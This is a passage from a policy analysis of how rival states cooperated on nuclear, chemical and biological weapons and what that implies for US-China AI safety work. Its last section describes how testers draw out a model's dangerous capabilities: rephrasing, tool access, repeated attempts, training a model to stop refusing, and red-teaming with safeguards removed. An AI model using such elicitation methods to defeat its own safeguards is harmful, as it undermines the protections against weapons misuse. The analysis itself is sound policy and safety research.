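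The Cox Report also left out what Americans had gained. In an article published by the Arms Control Association, an American who had twice visited China's main weapons laboratory wrote that his hosts had been at least as open as American laboratories were with Chinese visitors. But Hecker's account shows that openness had limits on both sides. While Hecker was visiting that laboratory in October 1994, it carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without his knowledge.

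Few politicians waited for a careful assessment. In March 1999 *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement, pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information and received an apology from the judge. The American government and Congress strongly discouraged contact with Chinese scientists, and China broke off relations with the US Energy Department's laboratories.

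The Cox Report may not have been the only reason the laboratory exchanges stopped. On 7 May 1999, less than three weeks before its publication, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia. Kimmel lists the bombing among the crises that led to a major pullback from US-China dialogues. But China's later terms for resuming the exchanges concerned only the spying charges, which suggests the charges mattered most.

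In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US National Nuclear Security Administration, wrote to propose a fresh start. Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general responsible for weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". A Chinese colleague told Hecker that Qian would not give way because many people in China had believed the American charges, and the pioneers of the country's weapons programme felt humiliated when even relatives seemed to think they had relied on stolen designs.

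The programme never resumed, and the United States lost one of its few sources of information about China's weapons complex. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) still described the subject as sensitive. Chinese weapons laboratories kept working with Russian ones until at least 2020.

Hecker defends the exchanges by saying he believes the Chinese visitors were more interested in how Americans organised a weapons laboratory than in any particular secret. A sceptic could fairly reply that knowing how to run a good laboratory is more useful to a rival than one warhead design, and that no rule on classified documents would protect that knowledge.

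### Civilian cooperation after the scandal

Civilian nuclear cooperation, which different Chinese institutions ran, recovered within a few years. In 2005 American and Chinese specialists held a second demonstration of how to protect nuclear material, again at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing. Before the 2008 Olympics they improved security at 11 facilities with large radioactive sources and removed thousands of other sources from 13 sites.

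Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China. He says it took several visits and workshops, which drew on American experience after the September 11 attacks, to persuade them to do more. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to interest Beijing in the risk of AI-assisted terrorism, although the approaching Olympics gave China its own strong reason to listen.

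The largest project was a training centre for nuclear security in Beijing. Presidents Hu Jintao and Barack Obama announced it in 2010, and the two governments signed a memorandum in January 2011, according to Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii. The centre opened on 18 March 2016. It teaches guards, inspectors and other specialists from China and the wider region how to protect and track nuclear material.

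The two countries also worked together in Africa. China had supplied Ghana and Nigeria with small research reactors, each of which ran on about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium. American and Chinese specialists and the International Atomic Energy Agency helped replace the uranium with a fuel unsuited to weapons, in Ghana in 2017 and in Nigeria in 2018. China took the old fuel back. The Nigerian project took place during President Trump's first tariff war with China. Like the return of Soviet-supplied fuel to Russia, it gave neither power access to the other's sites.

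Civilian cooperation survived the spying scandal but faded later. Hecker wrote in July 2026 that the two countries' military and technical cooperation in the nuclear field was "essentially nonexistent". No single dispute seems to have ended it. Hecker also sees little American political support for reviving it, and compares a recent congressional report on Chinese access to Energy Department research with the Cox Report.

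### Taiwan and the telephone

In recent years Beijing has more often stopped talks to protest against American policy on Taiwan. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island in August 2022, China cancelled three sets of military talks, including meetings on safety at sea. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) also lists the suspension of climate talks and of cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

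Most of the work China suspended was aimed at smugglers and other criminals, whom both governments had an interest in catching. As with the US-Russian work on nuclear terrorism, a focus on non-state actors did not protect the cooperation from a political dispute. But the suspensions were temporary. Climate talks resumed within months, and military and drug talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

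Arms control talks followed a similar course. The United States and China held their first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years in November 2023. Eight months later China put off another round, and its foreign ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists several packages approved since the November meeting, including $360 million in drones and munitions that circle before striking. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, suspects that Chinese leaders had other reasons too, partly because earlier talks had gone badly. If he is right, the arms sales gave Beijing an excuse to leave talks it did not value. Xi and Biden still reached the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons four months after the suspension.

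China seems to choose which talks to suspend partly by how much the United States wants them. A government can protest by suspending talks and lose little if the other side would miss them more. An AI dialogue that the United States visibly wanted more than China did would be vulnerable to suspension for the same reason.

The two defence ministries also have a telephone link for crises. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined the call, according to a Pentagon statement reported by CNN (2023), though many accounts describe it as unanswered. China's defence ministry confirmed that it had declined, saying that shooting down what it called a civilian airship "did not create the due atmosphere"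 for a conversation (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*).

The Pentagon wanted to talk because relations were bad, and the Chinese ministry refused for the same reason. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports that security experts saw this as a basic difference over how to manage a crisis. The two sides have also disagreed over the rank of the officials who should talk. The San Juan Daily Star reports that in 2021 American officials said three attempts to reach China's top military officer had gone unanswered, while a Chinese state newspaper said China had offered Austin talks with its defence minister. The AI incident channel agreed in September 2026 could fail for either reason.

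### Lists on New Year's Day

India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, in an agreement that came into force in January 1991. Every 1 January, each country gives the other a list with the latitude and longitude of its reactors, its plants that make, enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel, and its stores of significant amounts of radioactive material. The agreement does not mention warheads or the bases that hold them. Neither government publishes its list, and neither may inspect the other's sites to check the list it receives.

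India and Pakistan continued to exchange lists of their nuclear installations after the fighting of May 2025, when they attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days. On 1 January 2026, almost eight months after the fighting ended, they handed over their lists simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad. India's foreign ministry called it the 35th consecutive exchange since 1992, according to Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026), and Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) issued a matching account. The exchange of January 2002 was a harder test, because the two armies were then massing along the border after an attack on India's parliament.

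Few if any nuclear agreements require less than this one. An official in each capital gives a document to a diplomat from the other country's mission. Nobody has to travel, negotiate, pay or appear beside a rival, and most of the sites are already visible by satellite. Ending the exchange would save almost nothing, and it might look like a threat to attack a reactor. A more valuable agreement, the 1960 treaty that divides the waters of the Indus river system, had outlasted several wars, but India suspended it in April 2025 after an attack on tourists in Kashmir.

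The list exchange has produced few clear results despite its long history. No attack on a nuclear installation was confirmed in the 2025 fighting, but fear of retaliation or radioactive fallout would explain that at least as well as the exchange does. The exchange also has not led to inspections or to limits on either country's arsenal. It does give both governments a routine that they maintain even when relations are bad, and Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian news outlet, describes it as one of their few consistent measures of this kind.

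### Inspectors in Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil accepted far more scrutiny. Their joint agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to make a weapon. Dunlap notes in *Physics Today* that no other two countries have such an agency.

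In the late 1970s the agency would have seemed unlikely. According to Americas Quarterly (2015), military governments ruled both countries, each was developing technology that could produce material for bombs, and their armed forces had plans for war with each other. But the rivalry was easing well before the agency existed. They settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1980. By 1985 both countries had civilian presidents, who met at Iguazú Falls that year.

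Some mistrust remained. According to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, both governments still kept open the option of building "peaceful" nuclear explosives, in theory for work such as excavation, and had sensitive plants that were not under international inspection. In 1987 and 1988 the two presidents opened their uranium enrichment plants to each other. Meanwhile, Nuclear Engineering International reports, a joint group of experts met regularly and designed a system of mutual inspections. New presidents adopted the system in 1991, the same year the two countries agreed to form a common market with Uruguay and Paraguay.

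This order of events limits what the United States and China can learn from ABACC. Argentina and Brazil settled their main dispute first and accepted inspectors 12 years later, when neither had nuclear weapons to protect and both wanted closer economic ties. The agency was therefore more a result of better relations than a cause of them. The United States and China have not settled their dispute over Taiwan, both have nuclear arsenals, and they are trying to depend less on each other for advanced technology.

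The case of Argentina and Brazil offers some support for starting expert contacts early. Nuclear officials from the two countries began exchanging technical information in the 1970s, under the military governments, and the experts had a workable inspection plan ready when their presidents wanted one. No one can know whether the presidents would have reached the same agreement without these contacts. Some secrecy remained even with good relations. Brazil later put panels around its enrichment machines so that inspectors could measure the uranium going in and out without seeing the design.

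### Do only shallow measures survive?

The five arrangements differ in how much access they gave, what they cost and what could bring them down.

| Arrangement | Depth | Cost | Secrets at risk | Exposure to domestic politics | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China weapons laboratory exchanges | Visits and joint projects | Moderate | High | Very high in both countries | Ended in 1999 |
| US-China civilian nuclear security | Training, equipment and site work | Moderate to high | Low | Moderate | Recovered after 1999, later faded |
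| US-China defence telephone link | Conversation only | Very low | Very low | High during a crisis | China refused the 2023 call |
| India-Pakistan lists | One document a year | Almost none | Low | Low | 35 exchanges without a break |
| Argentina-Brazil agency | Regular mutual inspections | Moderate | Moderate | Low since relations improved | Still working |

The table only partly supports the idea that shallow measures outlast deep ones. The telephone link is as shallow as the list exchange, yet it failed when the Pentagon most wanted it. The civilian nuclear work required years of effort and access to real facilities, yet it flourished after the scandal that ended the laboratory exchanges. New START survived the Crimea crisis despite its intrusive inspections. Access to a rival's weapons scientists seems to have been a greater political risk than the amount of work involved.

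Timing may explain why the lists survived and the telephone call did not. India and Pakistan exchange their lists simultaneously on a fixed date, whether or not there is a crisis, so neither appears to be doing the other a favour. A crisis call comes when one side is angriest, and refusing it is an easy way to show that anger. Regular exchanges on fixed dates should therefore be less likely to break down than a channel that opens only after an incident, although this inference rests on very few cases.

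Joint work on AI misuse would probably have an aim similar to the civilian nuclear programme's, but its politics would be closer to those of the laboratory exchanges. The US government already accuses Chinese groups of copying American models, so a new theft could discredit the joint work even if the two were unrelated. Rules to prevent spying scandals are therefore as important as the choice of subject.

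How long cooperation lasts is also an incomplete measure of its success. The lists have lasted since 1992 and changed very little, while some American-Chinese work had effects that continued after Beijing broke off contact in 1999. By 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories to learn how to measure and account for nuclear material. Hecker credits them with laying the foundations of China's own safeguards system.

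## Have rivals managed to cooperate on chemical and biological weapons?

AI probably adds most to the danger from biological weapons, the area in which governments have the least practice checking one another. Nuclear inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, and a chemical arsenal usually runs to many tonnes, but a biological programme can start from a vial and use the same equipment as a vaccine plant. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, while the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and only a small support office in Geneva.

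### Syria's declared stockpile

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. Estimates of the death toll vary, but the American government put it at more than 1,400. Washington blamed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's ally, blamed rebels. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired it. American officials embraced the inspectors' report and Russian officials dismissed it, according to Arms Control Today's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* (2013).

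The two governments still agreed on a plan within four weeks. In the *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), dated 14 September, they said they agreed on the amounts and types of weapons Syria had. They gave Syria a week to list its stocks and sites, and wanted inspectors to have the right to visit any place in the country. They aimed to have production equipment destroyed by November and everything else eliminated in the first half of 2014. On Ghouta, they mentioned only "the prior use of these weapons in Syria" and did not say who was responsible.

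Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The head of the OPCW had earlier estimated that it held about 1,000 tonnes of agents, according to bpb, the German government's civic education agency. Because of the civil war, the United States and Russia preferred to ship as much of the material as possible abroad, and many countries shared the work.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
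| Packing the chemicals and driving them to the port of Latakia | Syria's government, with lorries from Russia and containers and tracking devices from the United States |
| Checking stocks and confirming their removal | OPCW inspectors, in a joint mission with the United Nations |
| Carrying the chemicals out to sea | Danish and Norwegian cargo ships, with escorts that included Russian and Chinese warships |
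| Neutralising about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals | The American ship *Cape Ray*, in the Mediterranean |
| Destroying most of the rest | Plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States |

Syria disabled its declared production equipment by the end of October 2013. It then fell behind schedule, and the first chemicals did not leave Latakia until 7 January 2014. When Russia annexed Crimea that March, about half the stock was still in Syria. The convoys continued despite new American sanctions on Russia, and the last load left on 23 June, a week before the deadline. Destruction continued aboard the *Cape Ray* until August 2014 and at commercial plants until January 2016.

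The removal therefore continued through a crisis that stopped joint research between American and Russian nuclear laboratories within weeks. As with the South African test site in 1977, neither power had to open its own sites. The OPCW and the United Nations ran the daily work, so American and Russian officials had less need to meet. Russia also had a special reason to see the plan through, because it had offered disarmament as an alternative to American air strikes on its ally. Nothing in the US-China talks on AI puts comparable pressure on either side.

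### Hidden bombs and five vetoes

The removal covered only what Syria had declared. From 2014 onwards, OPCW experts found gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly without satisfying them. Reports of chlorine attacks began in April 2014, before the last shipment had left. Syria could legally keep chlorine, which has many ordinary uses, but using it as a weapon breaks the convention.

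The two governments had agreed in the framework that if there were violations, the UN Security Council "should impose measures under Chapter VII" of the UN Charter, which permits sanctions and the use of force. But the council would still have to vote on any such measure, and both governments have a veto, so they had only postponed their disagreement about enforcement.

For two years they even cooperated on assigning blame. In August 2015 the council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the United Nations and the OPCW, to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. In 2016 the investigators concluded that government forces had carried out three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group one mustard agent attack. Russia disputed the findings against its ally but still voted to renew the team's mandate that November.

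This cooperation collapsed in 2017. In February Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the chlorine attacks. On 4 April sarin killed dozens of people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days later. Russia then vetoed a resolution condemning the attack. In October it vetoed a further extension of the team's mandate, two days before the investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible. Two more Russian vetoes in November ended the team's work. Russia correctly complained that the investigators had not visited the town, which was a real weakness. But Russia had vetoed the extension before it could read their conclusions, so poor evidence was probably not its only concern.

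Other countries got around the veto in 2018, when the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself. Russia objected but could not block this, because OPCW decisions do not have to be unanimous. Attribution continued, but the rivals no longer worked on it together.

The hidden weapons were found only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons in May 2026 with the new government's help, and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. The newspaper's Arabic edition reports that this was the first such verified destruction in Syria since 2014, and that the new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. OPCW members have since restored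 the rights they took from Syria in 2021. Removing 1,300 tonnes was still worthwhile, but the US-Russian agreement could not ensure that Assad declared all his weapons.

Russia's own arsenal raises the same problem. The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme spent about $1 billion on a plant at Shchuchye that destroyed Russian nerve agents, and in 2017 Russia announced that it had destroyed all of the roughly 40,000 tonnes it had declared. Less than a year later, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Russia used a Novichok nerve agent in Britain, and Dawn Sturgess died. Russia had never declared any Novichok, and it denies the accusation.

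### The visits that began in 1992

The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the three governments, with the United States and Britain, that kept the treaty's official copies. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, described the programme to Western intelligence, and Russia's President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on a way to settle the remaining doubts.

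American and British teams could visit any non-military biological site in Russia, take samples and interview staff. Russian teams would then visit sites in the United States and Britain on the same terms, and a working group would arrange visits to military sites. The visits to non-military sites took place in 1993 and 1994. The Western teams left suspicious of the size and design of some Russian plants. The Russians raised doubts about a Pfizer plant in Indiana because the US Army had built it to make biological weapons during the Second World War.

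The process stopped in the mid-1990s because the three governments could not agree on rules for the military sites. Russia insisted on strict reciprocity and never opened its defence ministry's biological laboratories. Its demand for equal treatment was reasonable in itself and resembles what Chinese scholars now ask for on AI. The visits had begun as a check on whether Russia had ended a programme it admitted to, but this demand turned them into a search in which each team had a reason to find something at the other's sites.

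Even full access might not have settled the matter. Paxton explains in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* that observers can infer almost nothing about people's intent from the biological tools they use, because the same tools serve medicine and weapons. A visitor who sees a large fermenter, for example, still has to guess what its owner plans to make.

Dismantling went better where the states that inherited Soviet weapons sites had nothing to hide. Kazakhstan inherited a factory at Stepnogorsk that could produce anthrax by the tonne, and let American specialists help dismantle it. In 2002 an American team worked with Uzbekistan to destroy anthrax that the Soviet army had buried on an island in the Aral Sea. Both projects succeeded in reducing the threat, but Russia took little part in either, so they are not examples of cooperation between rivals.

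### The protocol of 2001

While the visits were failing, the convention's members were negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The 2001 draft would have required members to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept occasional visits to them and submit to an investigation if another member made a serious accusation against them. That July the United States rejected the draft and said no amendment could fix it.

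American officials argued that the inspections would miss a determined cheat and would expose secret defence work and companies' confidential information. The earlier visits partly supported both arguments, because they had settled few doubts and had brought Russian inspectors into a drug company's plants. But the United States also had its own activities to protect. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects. The government considered them legal, but inspectors would certainly have asked about them.

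The talks needed consensus, so one objection was enough to halt them, although several delegations wanted to continue. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie, argues that the work could have gone on without the consensus rule. That is true procedurally, but the result would have been an inspection system without the country that had the largest biotechnology industry.

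### From protection to accusation in Ukraine

Cooperative Threat Reduction also paid for biological security in former Soviet countries other than Russia. Under an agreement signed in 2005, the Pentagon helped Ukraine's health ministry protect collections of dangerous microbes from theft and detect outbreaks sooner. The Pentagon says it spent about $200 million on 46 laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites.

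In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion, Russia presented this work as a secret weapons programme. Its evidence was the ordinary records of the cooperation, such as contracts and lists of microbes. The convention's members held formal consultations that September, which confirmed none of the accusations, and Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

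The laboratories might have been harder to discredit if a civilian health agency had paid for them. Publishing more about the work from the start could also have helped, although a government that wants a pretext for war can usually find one. Joint tests of dangerous AI capabilities carry a similar risk because they would also leave records. If officials wrote questions about disease to test a model, another government could later cite those questions as "proof" that the officials were interested in weapons. China's vote suggests that Beijing might support such an accusation even when the evidence is poor.

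### An AI system to check compliance

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." This was a surprise, because the US government had resisted talks on verification for most of the time since 2001. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the proposal a meaningful opportunity for those hoping to strengthen the convention, and Responsible Statecraft reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, endorsed it at once.

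Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, points out that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House issued no paper to explain it. A month later the United States (2025) told a UN committee that it wanted "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools", a looser aim than one verification system. It submitted no working paper to that December's negotiations in Geneva, but held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

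Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested at that event that AI could help governments fill in the convention's yearly information forms, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and improve the screening of DNA orders. He also said that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not explain how, and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how anyone could confirm that such a system worked, the speakers avoided the question.

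Software can compare thousands of forms and publications faster than people can, and it may detect when a laboratory has stopped publishing. But it depends on the data it receives, and a government with a secret programme will supply false data or none. The members would also have to agree on whose model to use. Beijing and Moscow are unlikely to accept an accusation based on American software, particularly since Trump in the same speech blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas".

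A lack of specialist staff also casts doubt on the proposal. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of President Biden's term, but at times under Trump it has had nobody working only on the subject, according to a Washington Post report summarised in UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026). Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, rejects the wider aim as well, calling proposals for an international agreement to control the use of AI in making biological weapons "disconnected from reality".

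### Five days left in Geneva

The convention's members have been trying again since 2022, when they set up a working group to find ways to strengthen it. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) notes that the group's mandate allows for legally binding measures. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025 and made modest progress in February 2026. By the end of its August session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

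That percentage overstates how close members are to agreement, because the remaining passages are the hardest and any delegation can still withdraw its consent to the rest. Members disagree about export restrictions, sanctions, who may pay for joint projects and whether later bodies must also decide by consensus. Russia and Iran have raised the most general objections in recent sessions. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) shows that the United States has also held up several points. Russia wants the report to leave room for its proposal that countries declare any military laboratories they have abroad. The proposal continues Russia's campaign over Ukraine.

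Tianjin University developed the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists, with Johns Hopkins University in the United States and an international network of science academies. Although American and Chinese experts had produced the guidelines together, their governments struggled to agree on a sentence mentioning them. The American delegation wanted to delete the sentence. China, which had first wanted members to "endorse" the guidelines, said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

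Delegates have one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026. A meeting of all members from 14 to 16 December is then supposed to choose dates for the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if adopted in full, the draft would not introduce inspections. It would create a further group to discuss compliance and verification, and two permanent bodies, one for international assistance and one for scientific advice.

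The advisory body may matter most for AI. Its experts would act as individuals and report to members every year, and they could form temporary groups on particular subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists the reporting schedule among the points on which delegates made measurable progress in August. The Brazilian chairman opened the August session by citing recent research that used AI to design new viruses. If delegates adopt the plan, American, Chinese and Russian specialists could discuss such work in one official forum, though they would give advice, not test models.

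### The chemical weapons body and AI

The OPCW already has an advisory process of this kind. It held a conference on AI with Morocco in Rabat in October 2024, and its scientific board set up a temporary working group on the subject from January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group held its second meeting that June in Shanghai, at a Chinese centre for AI cooperation with the BRICS countries (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). The group published its 124-page report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in March 2026.

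The group's main advice was that AI should add to human expertise without replacing it, and that people should keep control, according to the OPCW's slides on its work, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group saw significant opportunities and risks that governments could manage. Its members addressed only the science and left political questions to the OPCW's head and member states. This probably made agreement easier, but it also means the report doesn't commit any government to anything.

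OPCW members remain bitterly divided. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the convention and asked the organisation to identify who was using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. Britain also warned that AI could change the threat. The OPCW managed to study AI while its members were accusing each other of chemical attacks, perhaps because the experts had no power to judge those accusations.

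### Removing weapons and assigning blame

Rivals have generally cooperated better on removing or protecting dangerous material than on deciding who is to blame for an attack. The 2026 joint statement by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association fits this pattern, since none of its seven points deals with investigating an attack.

The pattern has important exceptions. For two years, the United States and Russia supported a joint investigation into who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and it produced usable findings. The 2001 protocol failed even though it was not directed at any particular state. In Ukraine, purely protective work became the basis of an accusation, so avoiding blame at the start did not prevent it later.

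A better explanation for these cases may be whose conduct was under examination. Russia helped to remove weapons from its ally as long as the ally could stay in power, and it accepted the investigators until their findings became too damaging. Russia resisted visits to its military laboratories, and the United States resisted a protocol that would have opened American ones. On this view, the two powers cooperate against third parties but stop when the inquiry reaches themselves or a close ally. The evidence is thin, however, because there are fewer than ten cases and the threat of American air strikes alone could explain the largest success.

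Misuse by non-state actors seems to be on the safer side of that line, but companies cannot always tell a private user from one who works for a government. Paxton reports that in September 2026 Anthropic for the first time documented incidents of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons. To judge what users intended, the company combined technical signs, such as whether they asked about microbes that could cause a pandemic, with social ones, such as their country and whether they hid their identity. If an American company flagged a researcher at a Chinese state institute on those grounds, Beijing would probably take this as an accusation against China. Chan's proposal that the two governments exchange information about people who try to misuse models would face this problem from the start.

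## Can rivals assess an AI model's weapons risk together without giving away secrets?

Chan's proposal involves exchanging information about people. Two governments could instead examine the AI models, which would avoid judging anyone's intentions. But the tests are hard to share, because a good test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon reveals what experts on weapons consider important.

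Suppose specialists write 100 questions to find out whether a model could guide an amateur through making a weapon. The questions must cover the steps where amateurs usually fail, so a rival who read them would learn which steps the specialists consider hard. The correct answers would explain how to get past those steps. If the specialists work for a government, the questions may also show how much that government knows. Even a pass mark can be sensitive. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, American agencies are developing a benchmark for models' hacking abilities. They intend to classify it, partly because the thresholds could reveal something about American cyber operations, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

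Testers' methods are sensitive too. A model's first answer often understates its ability, so testers use methods called elicitation: they rephrase questions, let the model use software tools, give it many attempts or train it to stop refusing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same methods can make a model better. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, greatly raised their scores on many tasks, and developers now build that instruction into some of their systems. A precise measure of a dangerous ability would also help anyone trying to develop a model with that ability, because they could see whether each change had worked.

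### The safest work to share

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers at Western universities and research groups, describe four risks for rivals who cooperate on AI safety. The work could advance AI abilities everywhere, including harmful ones. It could help the rival more than one's own side. It could expose secrets that aren't about AI, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks. And it could give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software both sides use.

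They considered these risks for four kinds of work and judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on two of them, writing shared protocols and researching verification. A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as how to decide that a model is too risky to release, and it mostly records what both sides already know. Verification research looks for ways to confirm a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Confirming a known claim usually reveals less than searching for something new. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computer cluster, is harder because a partner could tamper with it or use it for other purposes. Joint evaluations are also harder because they can expose methods for drawing out a model's capabilities and, for CBRN risks, the weapons knowledge used to write the questions.

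This conclusion rests on reasoning about the technology, because no rival governments are known to have tried joint CBRN tests of AI models. Bucknall and colleagues did not weigh the benefits, so a riskier kind of work could still be more worthwhile. They say their ranking is no reason to avoid evaluations altogether, and that tests for false or biased answers would expose few secrets.

Asia Society seems to reach the opposite conclusion, suggesting that CBRN risks may offer "the most tractable early agenda" for technical exchange because neither government wants weapons-relevant abilities to spread to third parties. It says cyber risks are harder to discuss because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and copying American models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University partly agrees. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she calls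 misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, though she would start with cyber risks as well as biology. She thinks the main obstacles are political rather than technical.

Both conclusions can be right, because one is about the subject of cooperation and the other is about the activity. Two governments could choose CBRN misuse as their subject and work only on shared protocols for assessing it. The disagreement is over joint CBRN tests, where Bucknall and colleagues have the better argument. A shared fear of terrorists makes both governments more willing to talk, but a leaked test question would be just as useful to a weapons scientist.

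Protocols can also contain secrets. Before the May summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) suggested in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the two countries exchange the best ways of red-teaming models for biological and chemical risks. Red-teaming means having experts try to make a system misbehave. The two sides could safely compare how many experts they use, for how long, and whether they switch off the safeguards first. Sharing the prompts that worked would be riskier, since they would also help an attacker.

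### What each country can already test

The most secret testing known to the public began in April 2024, when experts at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether it would give people dangerous information about nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

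It is unclear whether this work has continued. On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The Energy Department, which includes NNSA, then began reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of Anthropic technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Asia Society later described the nuclear testing as ongoing, but the sources it cites for this are from 2024 and 2025.

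CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, covers more companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations. Its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings.

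American testing has become harder to follow since then. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports. The June executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release, but the framework for these reviews was still confidential in September, and companies did not have to say whether they had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Its annual budget is $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, Lee and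 Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. A Chinese official who wanted to compare testing standards would currently have no published American framework to read.

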